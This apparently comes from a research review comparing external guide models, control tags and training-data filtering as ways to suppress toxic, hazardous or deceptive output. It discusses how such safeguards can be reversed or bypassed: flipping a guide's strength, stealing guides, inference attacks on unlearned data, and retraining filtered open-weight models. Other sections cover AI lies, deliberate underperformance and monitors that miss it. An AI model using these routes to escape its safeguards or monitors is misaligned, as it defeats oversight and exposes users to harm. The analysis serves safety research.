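| Trained on all writers, with the assistant | 42.6 | 85.9 |
| Never trained on the 20 writers, no guide | 39.8 | 98.2 |

(A wrong answer still scores about 40, presumably because it shares much of its phrasing with the right one.)

From the outside, the guided system looks a lot like a model that never learned about the 20 writers. But the first row describes the same deployed model with the guide off. The guide hasn't removed anything from the model, so the switch here is α, and anyone who can stop the subtraction gets all the knowledge back without training or clever prompting.

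Ji and colleagues say that their method loses none of the model's usefulness. That is true of their combined usefulness score, but the overlap score for the other writers fell by about 12 points. The forgetting can also produce odd answers. In one example, after ten rounds of training the assistant, the system replied that Newton was a fictional character. A user who reads that can guess that something is interfering with the answer.

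### Does changing the weights do better?

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) divides unlearning methods into those that aim to remove knowledge and those that only suppress its effects, and puts ULD in the second group. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies it the same way. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning", and says that methods that act while a model is running are external filters.

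Methods that change the weights try to remove the knowledge itself, but they also often seem to leave it in the model. The standard method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that the unwanted text becomes less likely. Ren and colleagues review evidence that the knowledge survives this. In one study, a model that gave a wrong answer to the full question gave the right one when researchers asked only part of it. In others, further training brought the material back even though the new training data didn't contain it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) likewise concludes that existing methods create an "illusion of forgetting", with traces remaining in the model's internal states.

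Retraining and guiding can both leave the knowledge in the model. Recovering it from a retrained model takes an attack, which may fail, while recovering it from a guided model only takes changing one setting. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing the output may be enough for harmful knowledge, whereas data protection law may require actual removal. For an assistant that must not insult people, a provider would probably accept suppression, as long as nobody else can access the setting.

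Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, offer a way to remove the setting. They use the DExperts formula with two small guides, one that has learned the unwanted material and one that hasn't. They can then train the deployed model to reproduce the guided probabilities by itself, which is called distillation. After that, the provider can delete both guides, leaving no α to change.

Merchant and Levy checked the result by asking for the forgotten answers repeatedly, in case one attempt succeeded. The distilled model revealed no more than a model that had never seen the material, and the version with guides attached also did well. This is encouraging for hosted services, where an attacker can do little more than keep asking, but it is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Merchant and Levy also argue that distillation changes more than surface behaviour, because its training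 signal is strongest in the middle layers, where earlier work located factual knowledge. But the knowledge could survive training that targets those layers, as it seems to survive gradient ascent.

### A guide on a filtered model

The claim that the deployed model has nothing to elicit is more likely to be true if the developer filtered its training data. The guide then has to catch what the filter missed and deal with unwanted text that users paste in.

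Ji and colleagues didn't build such a system, but the last row of the TOFU table is a reasonable stand-in for its deployed model. That model scores 39.8 without a guide, so switching a guide off wouldn't reveal the missing facts. These facts are unusually easy to isolate, though, because the 20 writers are fictional and facts about them appear nowhere else, whereas hazardous biology is spread across textbooks, papers and forums. A filtered model may also have no particular tendency to refuse, as Maini and colleagues' experiments suggested.

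Reversing the guide also has less effect when the deployed model is filtered. In the example of the crashed script, reversing the discriminator on an ordinary model raised the probability of "stupid" from 20% to about 83%. If a filtered model gives "stupid" only 0.5%, with 62% for "missing" and 37.5% for "using", the same reversal raises "stupid" to only 8.7%. Doubling the strength raises it to about 64%, so a strong enough reversal can still make a single common word likely.

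The cut-off that DExperts applies before reweighting can prevent even that. Liu and colleagues set it to keep the likeliest words that together made up 90% of the deployed model's probability. "Missing" and "using" already exceed 90% between them, so no value of α could bring "stupid" back. (Of course, someone who can change α can probably change the cut-off as well.)

A page of accurate laboratory instructions is much harder to produce with an external guide than an insult is. A deployed model that never learned the subject ranks the right next step no higher than many wrong ones, so the guide has to pick it out, which it can do only if it has the facts itself.

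The switch moves into the guide, and a provider can't easily avoid this by choosing a guide that knows very little, because a guide has to know a good deal about misbehaviour to recognise it in unfamiliar wording. Merchant and Levy tried guides that were just tables of three-word sequences, with no neural network. These did surprisingly well on questions close to the wording of the forbidden text, but they failed almost entirely on TOFU, where the questions are more complex. Ji and colleagues saw a similar effect on a smaller scale. When they left paraphrases out of their guide's training, the guided system's score for how closely it mimics a model that never saw the material fell from 0.52 to practically zero.

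### What someone could do with the guide

How dangerous that knowledge is depends on the guide's design. One way to rank the designs is by how much someone who obtained the guide would still have to add to get misbehaviour out of it. The ranking below rests on reasoning about how the guides work, because none of the experiments with them compares the hazards directly.

A classifier that scores finished text is the least useful to such a person, because it can pick the worst of a batch of replies but needs another model to write them. PPLM's tiny classifier is even more limited, as it only works on the activations of the model it was trained on.

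FUDGE's discriminator can also score unfinished text. It still can't write anything on its own, but it can rank possible continuations and so steer a model word by word. This is far more efficient than waiting for a bad reply to appear by chance.

The guide in *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) is a language model trained to write under both a good label and a bad one, so it contains the kind of control tag that an external guide was supposed to make unnecessary. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues also trained one guide on four news topics and found that it could steer towards others, such as "space" and "history", that had never been labels in its training. It did this well for short, neutral prompts and less well for long ones.

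An anti-expert misbehaves by default, so it needs no label. In practice, this makes it only slightly easier to misuse than GeDi's guide, because anyone who has that guide can easily type the label.

Two experiments give some idea of how well such guides write by themselves, though both concern positive and negative tone instead of harm. Krause and colleagues trained a 345-million-parameter guide on film reviews. They then had it continue the openings of 50 book chapters, both alone and while guiding a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model. Human raters scored the results from 1 to 5.

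| System | Positive tone | Resemblance to a book | Resembles a film review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 alone | 3.18 | 4.18 | 3% |
| Guide alone, negative label | 2.15 | 2.68 | 65% |
| GPT-2 with the guide, negative label | 1.98 | 4.02 | 7% |

The guide alone produced clearly negative text, but it kept turning passages from books into film reviews. Combined with GPT-2, it produced text that was at least as negative and still read like a book. Liu and colleagues found much the same when they generated text directly from the negative-review model used in DExperts. On neutral prompts, 24% of that model's continuations were positive, compared with 50% for GPT-2, but its text was much less fluent and tended to drift towards films.

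This suggests that a small guide is less dangerous alone than combined with a capable model. That favours filtering, because a filtered deployed model adds fluency to the combination but few harmful facts. But someone with a stolen guide could attach it to an unfiltered model from elsewhere. A shared vocabulary makes this easier but isn't necessary. Merchant and Levy matched tokens between models from different families, and guides from another family worked nearly as well as guides from the deployed model's own family.

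The risk a guide poses probably depends more on what it has learned than on its design. A toxic anti-expert takes so little data and time to train that stealing one would save a thief little work. A guide for hazardous biology could be much more useful to a thief, even if it was only a discriminator. ULD's assistant is an awkward case because it is trained to remember the documents that the provider wants forgotten. If those are private records, the provider would respond to a deletion request by training a second model on them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* raises a similar objection to methods that store the forbidden text in order to build prompts from it.

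The refusing guides tested on chat models, such as the retrained TinyLlama, are safer to keep. They were trained to decline, so a thief would gain little beyond an ordinary small language model.

### Running the formula backwards

All the formulas for combining a guide with a deployed model are symmetrical, so if subtracting a preference makes a kind of text rarer, adding it makes that text more common.

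Most researchers who developed guides have acknowledged that their methods could also produce harmful text. Dathathri and colleagues wrote that nearly the same mechanism as PPLM's could create more toxic language, but judged that their work would still do more good than harm. Yang and Klein warned that malicious users could produce misinformation with strong methods of control. Liu and colleagues thought that any controllable way of making text less toxic could be misused, for example to produce extremist writing. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022) states that its method "can be trivially applied to increase toxicity". Krause and colleagues presented this flexibility as an advantage, saying their results suggest that a model can efficiently generate text with any attribute that a classifier can accurately detect.

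Liu and colleagues tested steering tone in both directions. The positive steering described earlier used an α of 3.2. Reversing the guide by setting α to −3.2 lowered the share of positive continuations for neutral prompts from 50% to 4%. The reversed guide was also better at working against the prompt. On prompts that GPT-2 had almost always continued positively, negative steering made 64% of the continuations negative. Positive steering made only 36% positive on prompts that GPT-2 had almost always continued negatively.

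An automatic classifier trained on the same film reviews as the guides produced these figures, but human raters noticed the asymmetry too. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is easier to turn a positive text negative than to turn a negative one positive. If the same is true of safe and harmful text, a guide could work better when reversed to produce harmful text than when used as intended. Nobody has shown this, and the pattern may well be different for harmful instructions, which have to be accurate in a way that gloomy prose does not.

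DExperts' small guides had nearly the same effect on neutral prompts, so a small model that misbehaves can push a larger one towards text it would otherwise write much less often.

### What stays on the server

In a hosted service, the provider keeps the guide, its sign and its strength on its own computers. A chat user's message can contain a tag, or happen to resemble the context in which a model learned to misbehave, but it can't change α from 1 to −1. This is the main security advantage of an external guide over a tag.

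An external guide doesn't stop users from attacking the system through their prompts. The guide and the deployed model both read what the user writes, so a prompt can still make bad words very likely or take a form the guide doesn't recognise. A user who gets past the guide can reach whatever the deployed model has learned, which is a lot in an ordinary model.

The provider can also lose this advantage by letting customers set α. Liu and colleagues suggest that a practitioner or user could adjust α to suit the application, for example to get aggressively cheerful marketing text or a friendly chatbot. They plotted results for values from −3.4 to 3.4. A service that offered customers that whole range would give them the switch, so it would have to exclude negative values and probably values near zero.

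If the guide crashes or a software update accidentally leaves it out, an ordinary deployed model goes back to its unguided behaviour, and it may take a while for anyone to notice. Token Inoculation fails more safely, because its model refuses most hazardous questions if the provider's software doesn't add the token. A provider can give a guided system a similarly safe default by having the software stop generating text whenever the guide doesn't respond.

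### What token probabilities give away

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steer models by adding a fixed direction to their activations. They concede that someone could reverse the direction to elicit toxicity, but point out that this requires access to the activations, so it doesn't create new attacks on deployed systems that hide them. The same argument would apply to PPLM, but not to guides that reweight token probabilities. Programmers sometimes receive those probabilities along with the text, and can then attach guides of their own.

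How much customers can learn about what the guide suppresses depends on which probabilities the provider returns. If the software reports the deployed model's probabilities from before the guide changed them, customers can see what the guide is suppressing, and the guide protects only the written reply. If it reports the probabilities from after the change, customers see a mixture of the two models' influence. They could learn more if they also had access to the model without its guide, for instance through an older version that the provider still offered.

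The best evidence on this comes from research on attacks that try to work out which data a model has unlearned. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) reports that someone who can compare a text model's scores before and after unlearning can infer whether a particular text was deleted. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that access to both versions can also expose information about data that nobody asked to delete. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that some attacks need only the version after unlearning.

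These attacks targeted models with altered weights, so they apply to guides only by analogy. They also reveal only whether a text was in the training data, which is much less than reproducing it. The scenario in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* favours the attacker, who sees the model's logits, knows its architecture and has similar data to practise on.

Still, a guide could leave visible traces for the same reason, especially if it changes the model's probabilities too much. In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues made a model forget passages from the Harry Potter books. Before the model was trained on those passages, its continuations had an overlap score of 9.0 with the real text. Training raised the score to 17.0, and the guide then lowered it to 4.6, about half the original value. The guided system was avoiding the text more than a model that had not been trained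 on it would, and a customer who could see the probabilities might notice that some words were suspiciously unlikely.

More careful tuning reduces such traces. Merchant and Levy tested a version of their method that bans the words on which the guide and the deployed model disagree most. Setting those words' probabilities to zero would have made the ban obvious, so for their privacy tests they gave them the score of a moderately likely word instead. Over a broad range of settings, these tests couldn't distinguish the result from a model that had never seen the material. This hides what the guide suppresses, but a customer can still use the probabilities to steer the model with another guide. A provider can prevent that only by returning fewer probabilities or none.

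## What does a model lose if only its guide has learned the misbehaviour?

A filtered model with a guide has little misbehaviour for users to elicit, but it also has almost no experience of what it is supposed to avoid. That may be why Maini and colleagues' filtered model was slightly more compliant than their unfiltered one. However, their filtered model had no guide, and a guide might replace some of what filtering removed.

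### Toxic data makes a model easier to steer

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that developers should consider leaving toxic text in the pretraining data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, plus enough posts from the message board 4chan to make up between 0% and 25% of the data. Up to a 20% share, adding more posts made the unsteered models more toxic but also made the toxicity easier to remove.

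The main test used inference-time intervention, which changes the deployed model's activations as it generates text. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the units that gather information from earlier tokens, to tell toxic from harmless text. They then shifted activations away from toxicity in the 30 heads with the most accurate classifiers.

The table compares the model trained without 4chan posts ("clean") with the one trained on data containing 10% 4chan posts, the share that worked best with steering. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on responses to prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, the latter a set of unfinished sentences that GPT-2 tends to complete with toxic text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

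| Steering | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The toxic data clearly helped when steering was weak. Weak steering reduced the 4chan model's toxicity at least as much as medium steering reduced the clean model's, and it damaged predictions less. The advantage is less clear at higher strengths, because the same strength damaged the 4chan model's predictions more than the clean model's. With medium steering, the 4chan model had about the same loss as the clean model with strong steering. It was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly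 more toxic on the other prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

Li and colleagues think that a model with little toxic data doesn't develop a separate internal direction for toxicity. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of feature i. If toxicity overlaps with informal writing by 0.8, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from informality. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, rare features were more entangled than common ones, but they became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. In the real models, adding 25% 4chan posts to the training data raised the classifiers' average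 accuracy by only about one percentage point. But it also increased the number of heads with very accurate classifiers, and steering uses only the best heads.

This is decent evidence that toxic data helps methods that work through the deployed model's own representations. Toxic data also seems to help ordinary training. After DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the model trained with 10% 4chan posts scored 27.5. The evidence that toxic data helps against attacks is weaker. Against optimised attack strings, the strongly steered 4chan model complied with 38.5% of 200 harmful requests and the clean one with 46%, a gap that could be due to chance.

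Li and colleagues didn't test an external guide such as DExperts. Such a guide uses only the deployed model's word probabilities, so it might gain nothing from the 4chan model's better internal direction. It would also have more to correct, because the 4chan model was the more toxic of the two without steering.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that filtering toxic documents out of the training data makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters after removing documents that Perspective API scored above various toxicity thresholds. Models trained with stricter filters were less likely to write toxic text but worse at identifying it, even though the researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before testing it. The best results on every identification test came from an inverse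 filter, which removed the least toxic documents instead.

A provider with two models can avoid most of this trade-off by filtering strictly for the deployed model and using the inverse filter for the guide, whose own text never reaches a user. But filtering can also weaken a model more generally. The strictest filter, which removed 39% of C4, lowered the average score on question-answering tests by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model had less data, but that can't fully explain the drop, because a filter for low-quality text removed 54% and raised the average score by 0.7%.

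### Can a filtered model learn to refuse?

The results are different when the filter removes a subject instead of a tone. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. A small classifier identified the medical tokens in the pretraining data. The most effective version replaced those tokens with a placeholder and didn't train the model to predict them. The researchers compared this with masking, which also skipped the tokens as training targets but left them visible to the model, and with removing whole documents.

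With filtering, the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no visible effect on more distant subjects.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned chat versions of these models to refuse consumer health questions and to answer other requests normally. On new health questions, the model with medical tokens removed refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused other requests barely more often. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

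Their explanation is that a model trained on token-filtered data only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also account for the opposite result with toxicity. A model trained only on polite text has still seen most of the words in an insult, just not in that combination, so it can't recognise an insult by its vocabulary.

The same explanation implies that the model should struggle to make distinctions within the missing subject, and it did. Classifiers that read the filtered models' activations had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease, though they could separate medicine from other subjects nearly as well as classifiers that read the unfiltered model's activations.

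A filtered model can therefore learn to refuse a whole subject, which removes one of the main objections to filtering. But the ordinary requests in this test weren't medical, so the test doesn't show whether the model could refuse a dangerous question and answer a harmless one from the same field. Lee and colleagues found some evidence that knowing the hazardous answers makes refusals more selective in such cases.

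A guide that has learned the subject could make this finer distinction for the deployed model, but it usually couldn't provide the harmless answer. The filtered models' replies to health questions were often nonsense. In one, the model called bone cysts "a type of bacteria" and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". A guide can replace these replies with refusals, but a user with a legitimate question still gets no answer. For that reason, Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted customers a fully capable one.

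### Toxicity is visible in the text

For toxicity, a guide seems able to supply most of the judgement the deployed model lacks. Whether a sentence is insulting depends mainly on its words and context, which a guide can read. The DExperts results showed that a small guide can remove as much toxicity as a large one.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports the closest test of a filtered model with outside help. Its models were trained on filtered versions of C4, and a separate filter was added to their output. An output filter rejects text, whereas a guide model reweights words, but both keep the judgement outside the deployed model. On toxic prompts, the probability of toxic output was 63% with the mildest training filter alone, 31% with the output filter alone, and 16% with both. It fell to 8% when the output filter was combined with the strictest training filter, which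 kept only 22% of the documents.

Combining outside control with training filters worked better when the filters were stricter, which suggests that the deployed model doesn't need to learn toxicity for outside control to work. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) cites a similar result from earlier work, in which DExperts guided a model that had already received further training on non-toxic text. The probability of toxic output was 14%, much lower than with the further training alone. But that model had also gone through ordinary pretraining, so the result doesn't show how a guide works on a model that never learned from toxic text.

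A guide depends on the deployed model for good options. *DIRECTOR* (2022) notes the same limit for methods that rank candidate replies. This is unlikely to be a problem with toxicity, because a filtered model can produce plenty of polite replies. It matters more for dangerous requests, where the right reply may be a refusal that the model has never learned. A provider could train the deployed model to refuse, as Rathi and Radford did, or use a guide like the retrained TinyLlama, which can supply a refusal itself.

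### A lie can look like a mistake

Deception is harder for a guide to detect. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the assistant answers 1932 when the right year is 1937. The answer was probably a lie if the assistant reliably gives the right year under neutral conditions, and a mistake if it always gives 1932. A guide that reads only the conversation receives the same input in both cases, so it has to give them the same score.

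Researchers who label lies run into the same problem. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply in Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies, is a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise answers correctly. The label therefore depends on the model's behaviour in other conversations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that standard detectors often fail to carry over from one type of lie to another in this collection, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites the same pattern across seven kinds of lie.

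A provider may not always need to know whether a false statement is a lie. If the guide has learned when the bridge opened, it can steer the assistant away from 1932 whether the assistant is lying or mistaken. This doesn't work for the assistant's claims about itself. In one of the Liars' Bench settings, a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing the answer to a question. A guide couldn't determine from general knowledge whether that denial is true.

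Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that seems to contradict this argument. They identified lies by asking models the same questions under neutral conditions and under pressure, looking for contradictions, and having GPT-5 remove doubtful cases. They then asked the models to pick out the lies. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 just by reading the transcripts. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

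But in many of these cases, the conversation showed why the model might lie. One system prompt told a chess program that its operators would shut it down permanently if it played too well. The models were also judging their own lies, so the judge had the same knowledge as the liar. A small guide wouldn't have that advantage, and the smaller models in the experiment did little better than guessing.

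Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect lies, using half of the lie types. This raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model before fine-tuning. The researchers think the detectors learned surface features of each setting, such as agreement with the user.

These results are also discouraging for control tags. Each detector was the lying model with a LoRA module added, which makes it similar to a red flag token for lies. The detectors did not do well on new types of lie, which suggests that access to the liar's own weights does not make lies easy to recognise. The models also judged transcripts better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked whether "you" had.

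Reading the activations doesn't solve the problem either. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide some behaviour. One assumed the user was female and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers scored lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest replies. Detectors that used activations or word probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie. On the models trained to hide something, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

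A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest on the trained models, at 0.82. This suggests that a guide should see the deployed model's reasoning as well as its reply. The result is probably too favourable, because Cooney and colleagues had confirmed the hidden beliefs by checking that the models wrote about them. Other models may conceal more. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites work in which monitors of this kind missed 16 to 36% of successful attempts at deliberate underperformance.

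Reliable data for training a guide or a tagged model to recognise deception is also scarce. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that labelling strategic deception requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. A model that plays a dishonest character may only be following instructions, and a prompt may change what the model believes. In the experiment by Hopkins and colleagues, about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

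Filtering probably offers less protection against lies than against hazardous knowledge, because a model needs no examples of deception to make a false statement. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering out text about misaligned AI. But their explanation depends on words being unfamiliar to the model, so it may not apply to lies, which consist of familiar words.

Filtering could also remove useful knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that had read almost nothing about how AI systems behave in high-stakes situations, and calls it "likely ignorant" of considerations about harmful, deceptive actions. The paper suggests that developers could add stories in which an AI considers a bad action and rejects it, reframe ordinary discussion of misaligned AI, and filter out only the most harmful examples. The deployed model would then learn about misbehaviour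 without reading many examples of an AI carrying it out.

### When the guide is weaker than the model

Even if the text contains all the relevant evidence, a small guide may not understand it. Xhonneux and colleagues made this argument about disguised requests, and the poor results of small lie detectors support it.

A weak monitor can also mistake a model's lack of ability for deliberate underperformance. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied trusted monitoring, in which a model the developer trusts checks another model's work. The monitor tended to be more suspicious of wrong answers, whether or not the model had underperformed on purpose (the correlation between suspicion and correctness was −0.66).

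They also tested a detector that judged from the text alone. It caught 89% of deliberate underperformance when the honest and dishonest answers could come from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise the models' writing. A method that checked a model's consistency across contexts caught 67%, with false alarms on 5% of honest answers. A provider could run such a check alongside a guide, but the check needs more than the current conversation.

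A small specialised model can be enough to recognise a subject, however. Rathi and Radford compared classifiers for medical tokens by their F1 score, which accounts for both missed medical tokens and false alarms. ModernBERT-large, a general model with 395 million parameters, scored 0.81, while their own classifier scored 0.89 with 224 million. When trained on labels from a model with only 13 million parameters, their classifier became more accurate than that model at classifying tokens, but not at classifying whole documents.

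Filtering also makes the guide's task easier by weakening the deployed model in the field where the guide needs to understand it. On medical text, the largest token-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For models trained like these, computation grows roughly with the square of size, so that corresponds to a model of about 20 million parameters instead of 1.8 billion. This is an extrapolation, since the smallest model trained had 61 million parameters, but it suggests that quite a small guide could have learned more about the filtered subject than the deployed model. If an attacker disguised a request so well that only the deployed model understood it, that model would have little dangerous knowledge to offer in reply.

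This advantage may shrink as models improve. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from a few examples that slipped through the filter, or from documents supplied in the prompt. They cite work by O'Brien and colleagues in which supplying the missing information in the prompt defeated document filtering but not later safety training. They also expect that a model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length about a request about that subject, which would give a classifier more text to check.

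They also trained their classifiers on labels from models far more capable than the language models they trained, and they note that such labellers become harder to find as the trained models grow. For the largest models, filters and guides therefore have the same labelling problem as tags.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare a filtered model paired with a knowledgeable guide against a tagged model. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* combined filtered models with an output filter but had no tagged model. Korbak and colleagues compared filtering with tagging, and varied the cut-off score for both, but had no guide.

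Li and colleagues made a related comparison between their steered models and two kinds of tagged model, one trained with a numerical toxicity score attached to each sentence and the other with a short description. When prompted for non-toxic text, the tagged models scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, better than the 28.3 of the clean model with medium steering. On RealToxicityPrompts they scored 28.3 and 30.1, worse than the steered model's 20.4. The losses were almost equal, at 2.71 to 2.73, so neither approach was better overall. But the steering used the clean model's own activations, and a separate guide might have done better or worse.

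A fair comparison would use one labelled collection of text. Researchers would train a filtered model on the acceptable part, a guide on data that included the rest, and a tagged model of the same size as the filtered one on everything. They would add the guide's computation to the filtered model's when comparing the two systems. They would also need to test the filtered model without a guide and an ordinary model with the same guide, to separate the effect of the guide from that of the filter. A classifier other than the one that supplied the labels would have to judge the results.

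The tests should include hostile prompts, harmless questions close to the forbidden subject, and dangerous material that a user pastes into the conversation. The researchers should also give an attacker the bad tag in the tagged model and control of α in the guided one. Since toxicity, hazardous knowledge and deception seem to behave very differently, they would have to repeat the comparison for each, with guides of several sizes. A first version for toxicity needn't take much compute, because small guides and small tagged models have already given clear results separately.

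## What changes when the model's weights are published?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. Holders control the model's input and the software around it, and can train it further, so the developer can keep something from them only by leaving it out of the published files. What holders get depends on whether the developer releases a tagged model, an ordinary model with a guide, or a filtered model with or without its guide.

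### Models that still contain the knowledge

Someone who downloads a tagged model gets both the misbehaviour knowledge and the tag that activates it. Lee and colleagues restrict Token Inoculation, where the tag is a token, to closed weights. The token is safe on a hosted service because customers can't put it at the start of the reply, but someone with the weights can put it anywhere. It wouldn't be hard to find, because using the model requires its tokenizer, whose vocabulary includes the token.

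The developer could delete the token before release, or instead use a secret string like Si and colleagues' magic tokens. Such a string isn't listed in the vocabulary, so someone with the weights would have to learn it some other way. Both measures remove the easiest way to elicit the answers, but the answers are still in the weights, and a similar prompt or some fine-tuning may bring them out.

Warning tags such as the red flag token need software that watches for the tag and stops the reply, and anyone who has the weights can choose not to run that software. Any remaining protection comes from how the tags shaped the model during training. Some of it may survive careless use. Maini and colleagues' tagged model still complied with only about 8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics, though that fine-tuning wasn't meant to make the model comply.

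An ordinary model published with a guide is even easier to misuse, because anyone with the weights can leave out the guide and run the original model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of open-weight models have to deal with the hazardous knowledge itself, because users can remove any external safeguard.

A developer might try to build the guide's effect into the weights before release, for example by distillation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to make safeguards that were added late resist tampering, and reports that a few hundred or fewer steps of fine-tuning consistently undid them. Distilling a guide into a finished model is also a late change, so it may well be just as easy to undo.

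### A filtered model without its guide

If the developer publishes a filtered model and keeps the guide, the public copy lacks both the guide's steering and most of the knowledge of misbehaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested how lasting the effects of filtering are, but did not use a guide. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents about dual-use biology.

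Their filter has two stages. Software first searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stay in the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it labels hazardous. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

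For the main part of training, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data with the blocklist alone, which removed 8.4% of the documents. For the final stage, which uses more specialised text, they filtered the data for one version of the model with the blocklist alone and for another with both the blocklist and the classifier. Adding the classifier cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

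The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about fairly harmless biology related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and software compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

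The filtered models showed no visible loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. This finding covers subjects other than biology, so a filter that removes every text with two suspicious words could still weaken a model's knowledge of harmless biology.

### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on text about hazardous biology. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood.

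One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a model so that harmful text no longer produces the activations it used to. Before any retraining, it did about as well as filtering. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions didn't change. This matters for releases because many people fine-tune open models for innocent reasons.

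The filtered models were the most resistant in every tampering test except one. Tampering with activations while the model was running raised their scores on multiple-choice questions, but not on the version that hid the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than the missing facts.

They also concede that 10,000 steps isn't many. The retraining used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text is harder to get than computing time. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and the text for a real weapon would probably require rarer expertise. No one knows how good that text would have to be.

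A simpler way around the filter is to supply the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. The researchers comment that a person who can find such a document hardly needs the model. That is fair for questions like these, whose answers anyone can read in the document. A more capable model might also help someone understand or combine several documents, which this test didn't measure.

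Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using hazardous text in the prompt. A developer who withholds the guide could therefore publish a filtered model with some protection built into its weights instead. That should help against casual misuse, but no defence in the study was effective against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied a hazardous document in the prompt.

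Teaching the models false facts didn't help either. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, and mixed the altered documents into the last stage of training. The filtered models often scored higher on the hazardous questions afterwards. The researchers suspect that the altered documents made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions.

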